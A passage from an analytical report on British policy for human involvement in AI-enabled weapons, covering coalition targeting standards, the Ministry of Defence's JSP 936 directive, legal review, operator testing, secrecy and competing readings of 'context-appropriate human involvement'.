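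A coalition risks working to the standard of its most permissive member. According to The Cove's article, Australian commanders deployed with partners in practice "operate to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool". This is one practitioner's opinion, given without a count of cases, but it is plausible. The country that builds the tool is usually the first to choose the confidence score at which a target appears on the screen, and an officer with 90 seconds will not revisit that choice.

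Allies have good reasons to make their systems alike, which adds to the pressure. Tollast and colleagues recommend that coalition partners align their targeting policies, procedures and systems, partly to prevent two countries from striking the same target. They also want to keep strong legal safeguards. But a small contributor will have less influence than the US over the shared policies.

Defenders of shared systems reply, with good evidence, that each state keeps its own permissions and can refuse a particular use. Britain and Australia have joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the US has joined neither. The three countries have still fought together for years, and the cluster munitions treaty expressly allows joint operations with non-members. British forces did not take up the banned weapons even though their largest ally kept them. In coalition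 air campaigns, national officers can withhold their country's aircraft from a strike that its rules forbid.

The comparison works best for decisions that a state can see. A British officer knows when he is asked to use a cluster bomb, but he could much more easily accept a new threshold, label or update in a shared model without noticing. So the right to refuse probably protects British decisions about which weapons to own and which strikes to carry out, but gives weaker protection against changes in the software that presents the targets. No public case seems to show British forces carrying out a strike that an ally's standard allowed but their own rules would have forbidden, though such a case would be hard to detect from outside.

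On paper, the US has the clearer definition and the stricter testing requirements, so its rule is not necessarily the loosest. The concerns are recent American practice, including cuts to the offices that protect civilians, and the possibility that the US directive is about to change.

Refusal also has drawbacks, which grow as Britain depends more on the United States. Cole and Wilkinson write that Britain relies on American technology and will continue to, and that some British policymakers fear deepening their dependence on an untrustworthy ally. Some in Westminster worry about a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable a system British forces need. The White House evidently takes a similar danger seriously, because Trump's memorandum requires American agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly modify an AI system their forces depend on.

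Britain could ask for the same protection in its own contracts. A routine update may be more likely than a sudden shutdown to test whether the UK can refuse a supplier's changes. If British testers reject a new version of a model and the UK can keep using the old one, British standards still govern the weapon. If the supplier withdraws the old version, the ministry has to choose between software that failed its test and a drone that cannot find targets.

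## What checks would show what people actually decide?

Whoever has to make that choice will probably do so in private. The Ministry of Defence puts armed drones through several checks that relate to what people do, but outsiders see the rules far more often than the results.

Suppose the Army wants a drone that can search 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes and attack any military lorry it finds. In approval mode, it asks its operator before each attack. In search mode, it attacks by itself within limits that the operator sets before launch. It would face at least these checks:

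| Check | Question about people | Who signs it off | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules (JSP 936) | Where are people involved, and who is accountable? | The Army, senior officials or ministers, depending on the risk | The rules, not the assessments |
| Legal review | Can troops use the weapon lawfully? | Military lawyers | No |
| Testing | Do operators understand the system and its limits? | The project team and the officials who own the risk | Rarely |
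| Targeting directive and rules of engagement | Who may approve which attacks? | Ministers and senior commanders | No |
| Review after a strike | What did the weapon hit, and why? | The chain of command | Rarely |

### What the AI rules require

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is the Ministry of Defence's directive to everyone in the department who develops or uses AI. Its most useful rule is that a project team must set out, for every agreed context of use, where "context-appropriate human involvement is being exercised" and who is ultimately accountable. If the Army first plans to fly a drone over open farmland and later wants to use it near a town, the team must look again at how people control it.

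The team must also analyse which tasks are assigned to people and which to software in every mode, including search mode, to show that people remain in control of the drone's effects. This applies even if the Army expects to use search mode rarely. That matters for drones of the kind Al Carns wanted, which would let forces remove the human "when required".

An outsider with these two documents could answer most questions about who decides what the drone attacks. The directive calls for "as much transparency as possible" within the limits of security, but it does not require the ministry to publish either document.

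Who approves the drone depends on a rating of its ethical risk. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary (the ministry's second most senior official) or, "by exception", to ministers. The least serious stay with the organisation that wants the system, in this case the Army. The team rates the risk that remains once its safeguards are "in place and working as intended".

This is normal in risk management, but it is awkward when the safeguard is a person. The team might find that the software could well mistake a farm lorry for a military one, then lower the rating because it expects the operator to refuse bad targets. The lower rating means that a more junior official examines whether the operator can be trusted to do that. Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt it, at least when the operator is overloaded.

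Each part of the department must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors could check. The ministry wrote that its risk reviews give assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". But the directive does not provide for MPs to see the reviews or the statements, so MPs have to rely on a minister's account of what officials reported.

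Teams that cannot yet comply with the directive have some leeway. The cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state" and tells these teams to "plan a route to compliance". The directive's second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research arm. The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised version seems to be public.

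### The lawyers and the testers

At several points during a project, military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre carry out the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires. They consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a military target.

None of these questions is directly about human involvement, but the lawyers' advice may still require it. If the drone sometimes confuses farm lorries with army ones, using it may be lawful only where somebody has first checked that the area is clear of civilians. The lawyers can write that condition into their advice, and it should then appear in the instructions for use. The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, and the ministry treats its own as confidential legal advice, so a condition that protects civilians could exist for years, or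 be dropped, without Parliament knowing.

Testing is more likely to show what operators do. The Ministry of Defence requires users to take part in tests, which must cover all the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including difficult edge cases. Much of this testing may happen at the Uncrewed Systems Centre, which will be the focal point for testing British military drones, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*.

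JSP 936 does not specifically require anyone to measure how often operators catch the software's mistakes. Such a test would be easy to design. Testers could show an operator 200 proposed attacks, 50 of them on civilian lorries that the software has labelled as military. If the operator refuses 45 of the 50 when handling one drone but only 20 when handling ten at once, approval is a much weaker safeguard with ten drones. At 30 seconds each, the 200 decisions would take 100 minutes. People check less carefully when mistakes are rare, so a more realistic test would hide the 50 errors among 1,000 proposed attacks and take a little over eight hours.

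The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a call from some of the ministry's advisers for ways "for the human to disagree with the machine". Alex Blanchard of SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, told the same meeting that false information from targeting software causes harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. He concluded that safeguards must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output. Testers can measure this in approval mode. In search mode nobody is there to disagree, so they have to test whether the person who sets the limits, given a map and recent pictures, chooses an area that turns out to contain only military lorries.

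### What survives after the strike

The targeting directive and the rules of engagement determine who may use each mode. They might let a captain use approval mode anywhere in the brigade's area but require a colonel to authorise a search. JSP 936 says only that a new system "may require an assessment" of its effect on these rules. The forces keep the rules secret because an enemy who knew that British drones would not strike within, say, 200 metres of a school would park vehicles there.

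The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies in both modes. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, argues that AI may strain the law even where it only informs a targeting decision. A reviewer would therefore need a record of what the software had shown the officer, as well as a record of the approval.

An attack drone destroys much of that evidence when it explodes. If the link was working, the operator's station should still hold the video and the approval. If Russian jamming cut the link and the drone attacked on its own, the only thing left may be the launch order, with its area, time limit and type of target. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drone's code because its memory was unencrypted, but the British Army would have good reason to encrypt its own drones. In search mode, the launch order is therefore the record of human involvement, and it is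 useful only if somebody keeps it and notes what the commander knew at the time.

A review can find out how people used targeting software, but its findings may not be published, as the strike on the school in Minab shows. The Pentagon announced an investigation in March 2026, and more than six months later it had published nothing, according to Drone Wars UK. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg anonymously that some staff had relied too much on the AI in the Maven targeting system, and that some had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. People apparently approved targets believing that the software was making this check when it was not. The public has this unusually specific evidence about how people make decisions with such software only because officials talked. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target.

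British reviews start from a weaker record of what went wrong. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Iain Overton (2026) of the charity Action on Armed Violence criticises the ministry's "failure to record civilian harm". For years the ministry acknowledged one civilian death in its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, compared with thousands of enemy casualties. Careful planning may have kept the number low, but a camera above a building does not show who was inside, and a force that seldom investigates on the ground will find few civilian dead. Reviewers will not ask who approved a mistaken strike, or how long they looked, unless someone has recorded the mistake.

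### A new version every three weeks

These checks work best on a finished product. But *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article on weapons reviews, describes it as a "now-familiar point" from Ukraine that battlefield technology outpaces armed forces.

Suppose the drone's makers release new software every three weeks and a full legal review takes eight weeks. Lawyers who start reviewing version 1 will finish when soldiers are already using version 3, so they will have approved software that nobody uses any more. If the Army waits for each review, soldiers will go without improvements in the meantime, including corrections that would spare civilians.

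The treaty does not settle which updates need a review, because it covers a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" without defining when a modified weapon becomes a new one. A better navigation map probably does not need one, but adding people on foot to the list of targets surely does.

The Ministry of Defence requires tests of both old and new behaviour after every update, to check that the model has not lost one skill while learning another. It also requires risk management that can keep pace with the software. The ministry warns that continuous releases are potentially "problematic for dependable systems", because engineers are already writing the next version while the last is still being tested. But JSP 936 does not specify which updates must go back to the lawyers or how quickly the lawyers must respond, and the ministry does not seem to have published an answer elsewhere.

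Checks can also miss an update that reduces the human role without changing the drone's accuracy. One update might cut the time an operator has to refuse an attack from 20 seconds to 8. Another might make the drone switch to search mode by default when it loses its link. Tests on stored pictures of lorries would give the same score after either update. The duty to re-examine how people exercise control applies when the *context of use* changes, but here the drone is still flying over the same farmland. A "material" change should also lead to a new ethical risk assessment, but the project team will usually be the first to decide what is material.

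The ministry could instead ask its lawyers to approve a set of limits: the largest area, the longest search, the permitted targets, the minimum time an operator must have to refuse, and what the drone does when it loses its link. Updates within the limits would go out after automatic tests, and any update that exceeded one would go back to the lawyers. This would not need a new principle, because JSP 936 already requires teams to constrain a system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. But a team in a hurry will ask for generous limits at the start, such as an area of 100 square kilometres, which would save the lawyers a lot of work without protecting anyone.

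### Who is watching from outside?

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel was the closest thing to regular outside scrutiny. The Ministry of Defence set it up in 2021 to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge", and intended it to meet several times a year. It had no decision-making power, and it dealt with principles and policies, not the approval of individual weapons.

Its members included serious critics, such as Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Mariarosaria Taddeo. In the Lords, Lord Browne had quoted Taddeo's warning about loose definitions. Drone Wars UK (2023) had to use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain early minutes. These showed that the ethical guidance was still in draft and that there was "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". The ministry later put minutes on its website.

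The panel held its eleventh meeting on 3 December 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence. It lasted 90 minutes and was the first since February. Members said the Strategic Defence Review had missed an opportunity by not recognising the ministry's responsibility for shaping the law and norms on military AI. They also asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule.

That seems to have been the panel's last meeting. Drone Wars UK reports that the ministry has since replaced it with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The new name alone is weak evidence that the ministry cares less about ethics, since the group could have the same members and a stronger remit. But the group had reportedly not met by November 2026. If so, neither body advised the ministry while it published the Defence Investment Plan, while Carns argued for removing the human "when required", or while Britain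 gained access to Ukraine's battlefield data.

The same organisation reports that ministers gave Taskforce RAID, the unit meant to speed up military AI, "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". The wording suggests rules on spending and contracts, but it is unclear whether the controls include JSP 936. A minister could settle this with a brief statement.

### The case for secrecy

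In February 2026, an MP asked about the scope of an AI project for cyber defence. Luke Pollard declined to give it, writing in *Electronic Warfare* (2026) that the ministry does not routinely comment on the development or performance of its AI projects because doing so could harm national security "by revealing sensitive details about current or emerging systems". The ministry has also refused to give Drone Wars UK or the national press details of three RAF programmes called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The group still compiled a list of 26 military AI programmes, so the existence of most of them is not secret.

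Pollard's reason is good for some facts about the imagined drone. If Russia knew which lorries the drone's software fails to recognise, it would paint its own to match. If Russia knew that the drone stops its attack when it loses its link, it would buy more jammers. The reason is much weaker when applied to whether anyone approves an attack, or to the rank of the officer who does.

Drone Wars UK's *Challenging increased secrecy around Britain's military programmes* reports that ministers have told MPs drones are "intelligence assets", on which the government does not comment. At a freedom of information tribunal, the judge asked whether the Ministry of Defence accepted public oversight of its work. The ministry's witness agreed that there should be oversight, but "behind closed doors", by selected MPs.

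The group regards that as an even more serious step backwards, and it would be if closed sessions replaced public answers. Closed sessions held in addition to public answers have more merit than the group allows, because a few MPs with security clearance could read the ethical risk assessment for a particular drone, which ministers are unlikely to disclose in reply to a written question. Parliament already has a committee that oversees the intelligence agencies in this way.

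### What testing and disclosure would reveal

Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness, and warn that rapid investment without them may undermine the security it is meant to provide. The ministry can reply that it already tests its systems. In April 2026 Pollard described its procurement and assurance of AI as "rigorous", according to Parallel Parliament. A new mandate could make the testing independent. At present a project team largely sets its own tests and reports to superiors who want the drone. An outside tester with the power to delay a release could run the experiment with 50 hidden errors and report how many the operators caught. That might add a few days to each major version, which a team with a deadline of six to nine months could manage. Repeating it for all 17 updates a year would be harder.

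Britain may not have enough people to run these tests. Researchers at Imperial College London found that defence and security organisations differ widely in how well they test AI, with some only starting, and that a shortage of skills in government drives demand for outside testers. The trade body techUK argues in *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that assurance means rigorous tests "under realistic and adversarial conditions", and that people often mistake it for compliance. Some techUK members could sell such tests, but the argument is sound, because an operator who refuses 45 bad targets out of 50 in a quiet office may refuse far fewer in a cold vehicle with a jammed video feed. Realistic tests take up range time. They also let more people see a weapon's weaknesses, so the testers would need security clearance.

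Contracts affect what the ministry itself can find out. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* recommends contracts that secure rights to data and continued assurance throughout a system's life, which standard defence contracts do not cover. If the supplier owns the logs, the ministry may be unable to check how long operators looked at each target, or to run its own tests on later versions of the system. JSP 936 says only that contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms. Firmer terms would raise prices and deter some companies, but they would not reveal anything to an enemy.

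Calls for openness tend to be less specific. UNA-UK reported growing cross-party agreement at the roundtable Stop Killer Robots co-hosted that more regulation and transparency are needed. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Overton criticises secrecy and weak safeguards in similarly broad terms. The effect of greater openness would depend on which facts the ministry published.

For each type of weapon in service that can select its own targets, the ministry could publish whether a person approves every attack, can stop it, or only sets limits beforehand. This would be the most useful disclosure and among the easiest, because the ministry should already have the information. JSP 936 requires teams to write it down. The government could add it to the annual report on the Defence Investment Plan. Naming the category would reveal little, since Carns has already told a newspaper that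 some British missiles find and strike targets by themselves.

Annual totals of targets proposed and refused would show whether approval means much in practice. If software proposed 5,000 targets and officers refused none, either the software was extremely good or the officers weren't really deciding, and the hidden-error test would help show which. An enemy could use the totals to work out how fast British forces can strike, so the ministry might publish them a year late or withhold them during a war. A public record of suspected civilian deaths, with the ministry's finding on each, would help show the consequences of those decisions. It would need investigators and would sometimes embarrass an ally whose intelligence was wrong.

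Some facts would have to stay secret, especially what a drone does when it loses its link to its operator. The MPs who met in private could ask about that, if they could also see the launch orders.

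## Could any planned weapon break the wording?

Even if MPs could read every launch order, they would still need a standard for judging the orders. The 2022 sentence requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", but this wording has two reasonable interpretations.

On the loose reading, human involvement at any stage can be all the context calls for, whether that is an engineer writing the list of targets, an official approving the weapon or a soldier launching it. On the strict reading, somebody must understand the particular attack and be able to limit it.

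The ministry's explanations mostly favour the loose reading. In 2022 it accepted that people can exercise control by setting parameters in advance, and in 2024 it counted decisions made far from any battlefield. But the ethical principles it published with the 2022 sentence favour a stricter one. In them, the ministry wrote that the level of control would vary, but that the ability to exercise human judgement over the outcomes of AI systems "is essential". The outcome of an attack drone is whatever it hits, and an engineer who finished work on it three years earlier cannot exercise judgement over that.

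The strict reading does not necessarily require a live link to the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an update of its 2025 paper, argues that an autonomous weapon's attack begins when a person activates it, because nobody can assess the strike after that. The commander must therefore be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. If the limits are tight enough, a commander can do this for a drone that then flies out of contact. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military education website, says more bluntly that decisions made during earlier phases "cannot substitute for this control in use". It suggests that some weapons may have to work at human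 speed.

The person also has to understand the machine. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee a story she had heard from a safety researcher about a navy pilot who meant to fire a dummy missile during an exercise. A simple automatic function detected a blockage in the tube he had selected and switched to another, which held a live missile. The pilot chose the moment and fired, which would be enough human involvement on the loose reading but not on the strict one, because he did not know what his aircraft would do.

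### Four attacks under the two readings

| Attack | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A drone finishes an attack on a target that a person chose | Passes | Passes |
| A drone searches an area for a class of vehicle | Passes | Passes only if the commander can foresee what it might hit |
| A swarm attacks after one approval for the whole group | Passes | Passes only if that approval covers every target |
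| A person accepts software's recommendations at speed | Passes | Fails if there is no time to judge each target |

The two readings give the same result for a drone that finishes its pilot's attack after jamming cuts the link, because the pilot has just judged the target lawful. The 2022 sentence probably does not cover such a drone anyway. The ICRC also excludes from its definition weapons whose only autonomy is in functions such as navigation or locking on to a target someone has already defined.

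On the loose reading, the order to launch is enough, however large the search area. On the strict reading, the same drone can pass in one attack and fail in another, depending on how large an area it searches. Suppose there are two civilian vehicles in every square kilometre and the software mistakes one in a hundred of them for a tank. A drone that searches 1 square kilometre has about a 2 per cent chance of making such a mistake. If it searches 25 square kilometres and meets 50 civilian vehicles, the chance is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99 to the power of 50), unless it finds a real tank first. An inspector therefore could not tell from the drone alone whether its next attack would pass.

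The law already forbids the worst of these searches. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate such a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The strict reading therefore requires little more than what a commander already needs in order to obey the law.

Whether a swarm would break the wording depends on what the drones may do after an operator approves the attack. If the operator approves ten tanks as targets and the drones only work out which drone hits which tank, one judgement covers the whole attack, because the same ten tanks are destroyed however they are allocated. If the drones may also pick new targets on the way, nobody has judged those targets.

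The ICRC also worries that complex swarms may behave in ways nobody designed, so that a commander can only assign probabilities to what they will do. It concludes that machine-learning swarms of this kind would probably be unlawful however anyone used them. This seems to go too far. Gunners also work with probabilities, since they know roughly how far from the target a shell may land but not exactly where. The test for a swarm should be how widely its behaviour can vary and whether civilians are within reach.

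Under the fast approvals, a person approves every attack. This satisfies the loose reading, and the original sentence may not apply, although Luke Pollard's wider version of February 2026 would. But an officer with four seconds for each target can hardly have understood the attack, and the panellists at the Westminster roundtable that UNA-UK reported would agree. So under the strict reading, an attack with a *human in the loop* can fail, while a drone that nobody is watching can pass if its search was small, short and well prepared.

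No planned British weapon seems likely to fail the loose reading. The closest to failing may be ASGARD, the Army's targeting network, if the Army connected it to its attack drones. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* quotes a report in The i Paper that ASGARD is technically capable of running without human oversight. Insiders did not rule out letting it do so if "ethical and legal considerations changed". If they did change, and ASGARD found a Russian gun, chose a drone and launched it without human approval, that would come close to a weapon that activates itself, which was James Cartlidge's test for full autonomy. But an officer would presumably have switched the network on beforehand, much as a ship's captain switches on the Phalanx gun, and a minister could call that human involvement.

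### The case for a flexible phrase

No fixed amount of human involvement would suit both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a town. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 25 km in about 15 seconds. If four of them approach a ship together and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, there is time to approve only one, so the ship could be lost if a person had to approve every attack. But a rule loose enough to save the ship would be much too weak for the drone, which can often circle for another minute while somebody checks whether a lorry is carrying ammunition or food.

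The law of armed conflict also uses imprecise terms. Commanders must take "feasible" precautions and must not cause "excessive" civilian harm, and the treaty gives no figure for either. Few lawyers would call those duties meaningless. Precise rules can also lead people to follow the wording and neglect the purpose. If operators had to look at every target for at least ten seconds, a tired one could comply by staring at the screen for that long without assessing the target.

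Britain's allies also use flexible wording. The Cove notes that NATO's principles, like the American directive, refer to "appropriate" levels of judgement. A far more rigid British standard could make it harder for Britain to fight alongside its allies.

This is a convincing argument against requiring the same human involvement everywhere, and most critics accept it. Nolan, who has worked with the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told the Lords that the campaign was not asking anyone to give up missile defence. But a standard can vary with the circumstances and still have a minimum, just as speed limits differ between roads and drivers can still break any of them.

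The comparison with "feasible" and "excessive" is also weaker than it looks. Courts, other governments and decades of legal argument have given those words some meaning that no single army controls, whereas the ministry decides for itself, usually in private, what is "appropriate" for a British weapon.

### Is it "vague to the point of meaninglessness"?

Drone Wars UK used those words about the 2022 policy in a post on ASGARD's 26 suppliers, adding that nobody can know how the policy will work in practice. Article 36 made a similar complaint in 2022, saying that the phrase "could mean almost anything" and that the armed forces were in effect telling the public to "leave it to us". Taniel Yusef, a researcher at Cambridge who also works with Stop Killer Robots, told the Lords that the phrase doesn't specify which contexts count, who decides what is appropriate, how they measure it, who can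 see the result or how anyone verifies it.

The ministry wrote that there "must be" human involvement, so a weapon with none at any stage would break the policy. The charge that the sentence forbids nothing would be correct if "appropriate" could mean no involvement at all, but "must be" excludes that reading. Even so, the sentence rules out very little, since every weapon has a designer and a buyer, and so far a person has always switched it on. To forbid a weapon that anyone might actually build, it would have to set a minimum level of human involvement in the attack itself.

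The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 ethical principles come closest to stating one. Under them, the officer or official responsible for a system should not accept that role unless satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks". An officer who could neither limit nor stop a drone's search over a town should presumably refuse the role. The principle is weak because the person who accepts the role also judges whether the control is sufficient, and has no set standard for doing so.

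In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the UK Ministry of Defence also promised that commanders would have "effective controls or limits" that enable them to meet their ethical and legal obligations. This sets a minimum standard, which a drone would breach if it were sent over a busy town to hunt for a vehicle that its software cannot tell from a bus. The charge of "meaninglessness" is therefore too strong. But the law already forbids that attack. If the minimum is whatever the law requires, the promise adds only a reference to ethics.

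JSP 936 requires project teams to record where people are involved, but it does not seem to set a minimum level of involvement. Scientists at the ministry's research laboratory have made the fullest attempt at the "further elaboration" that Baroness Goldie mentioned to Parliament in 2022.

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, use six measures of control that a NATO research team developed. The person needs a real choice between courses of action, a way to change what the system does, and time to do so. They must also understand the situation and the system, and be able to predict how the system will behave. The officer with four seconds for each target has a choice and can refuse, but has too little time and therefore probably too little understanding. Boardman and McNeish discuss the term "nominal human control" for the extreme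 version of this, in which somebody is present mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame.

They also accept that people may have to exercise control before the attack, for example when communications fail or when there are too many machines to supervise. In that case, they write, whoever sets the limits has to think through the moral, ethical and legal problems that could arise later. This is a demanding version of the "parameters" in the 2022 policy and would fit the strict reading well.

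The six measures would help an official compare two weapons, but not reject one, because they are matters of degree with no pass mark. The paper also carries a note that it does not represent the ministry's views or its current or future policy.

Drone Wars UK therefore slightly overstates its case. The published texts do contain a minimum, but it is either the existing law or a judgement left to the person in charge. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, told the Lords that the concept "could get some traction", but that the work of deciding what it meant had "yet to be done". The laboratory has since done some of that work, but the ministry has not adopted the result.

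### Limits that would supply a minimum

Article 36 and the Red Cross have both proposed limits that could serve this purpose. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people, that could change their own conditions for using force, or whose conditions for using force nobody can properly understand. Users of any other autonomous weapon would have to control when, where and for how long it operates. By 2025, the group also listed limits on the types of target and the scale of the operation among the things effective rules needed (Article 36 (2025)).

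The ICRC would likewise ban autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow others to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. That would rule out attacks on a pickup that soldiers have borrowed, which is a lawful target only while they are using it for military purposes and may look identical on camera to one carrying a fleeing family. The ICRC also wants limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, no civilians present, and a person who can intervene in time or, where necessary, a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon.

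These proposals largely don't cover two of the four attacks, those in which a drone finishes a pilot's attack or an officer quickly approves software's recommendations. Their limits apply to a drone that searches for targets on its own and to a swarm whose drones choose their own targets. Neither organisation gives figures for area or time, so the entries for these are a judgement about what they would accept.

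| Proposed limit | Drone searching an area | Swarm approved once |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Allowed for tanks, not for vans carrying soldiers | Allowed for a tank company, not for every vehicle in a mixed convoy |
| No attacks on people | Allowed if it hunts only vehicles or equipment | Allowed on the same condition |
| Area, time and scale | Probably allowed for 1 square kilometre and 5 minutes, probably not for 25 and 30 | Allowed only with a cap on the number of strikes as well |
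| No civilians present | Allowed over a cleared training area, not over a town | Allowed only if everywhere the drones can reach is clear |
| Ability to intervene | Allowed with a working link, or perhaps with a timer that disables it | Allowed if one command can stop all the drones, or perhaps with timers |

A timer is a poor substitute for a person. It can end the search after five minutes, but it cannot call off a strike in the fourth minute if a bus pulls up beside the tank. The reason to accept a timer is that jamming can cut the operator's link to the weapon, and relying on one makes the other limits more important.

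The ship's missile defence passes all these tests. Missiles are military by nature, the engagement covers a small area of sea and lasts seconds, there are usually no civilians nearby, and a sailor can switch the gun off. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons now in use operate under similar conditions. The ministry's best example is therefore a good reason not to require approval of every shot, but it is not a reason to reject limits like these.

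The limits would still have military drawbacks. A British drone that searched for its own targets could not attack the ordinary vans that carry soldiers in a war like Ukraine's. It also could not attack infantry, even where a commander had good reason to think that the only people in a field were Russian soldiers crossing it. The ICRC argues that a soldier can become protected within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight, and that software is unlikely to recognise this reliably. That argument is more persuasive for soldiers lying wounded in the field ten minutes later than for soldiers still crossing it. The ICRC also accepts that some of its limits go beyond existing law, so a British government could reject them without breaking its word.

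Governments have come close to agreeing on what the phrase requires at a minimum. A UN Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its *Rolling text* (2025) requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is nearly the British phrase but with stronger words in place of "involvement". To meet this requirement, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes, among other measures. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and ensure that it can be deactivated in time or will disable itself. This supports Enemark's view that a flexible phrase can carry definite requirements. The agreement was only provisional, however, and the measures are worded as things states "should" do.

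The draft has since changed. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the measures on human control but complained that the restriction to targets that are military by nature had gone. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep a requirement that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it understood the text neither to rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised earlier nor to require constant direct control. A commander who sets narrow limits could satisfy both Türkiye's reading and the strict one, but limits of 25 square kilometres and 30 minutes might satisfy only Türkiye's. Even the longer text therefore leaves room for the loose reading unless someone adds numerical limits.

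An earlier draft would have covered some of the fast approvals, such as a drone whose operator clicks "approve" without time to look. Article 36 (2024) quotes the July 2024 version, which counted weapons as autonomous if they needed "only nominal human input after activation", and treated them as lacking context-appropriate human involvement. The December 2025 version omits that sentence. Even the July 2024 wording might not have covered an ordinary gun that fires at targets recommended by separate software.

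The UK did not join the 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, that declared the draft ready for formal negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The government could still adopt the draft's limits without a treaty, and its absence from the declaration does not show that it objects to them. Ministers could add to the policy a maximum area, a maximum time and a list of permitted targets for each type of weapon. A search that went outside these limits would then break the wording on either reading.
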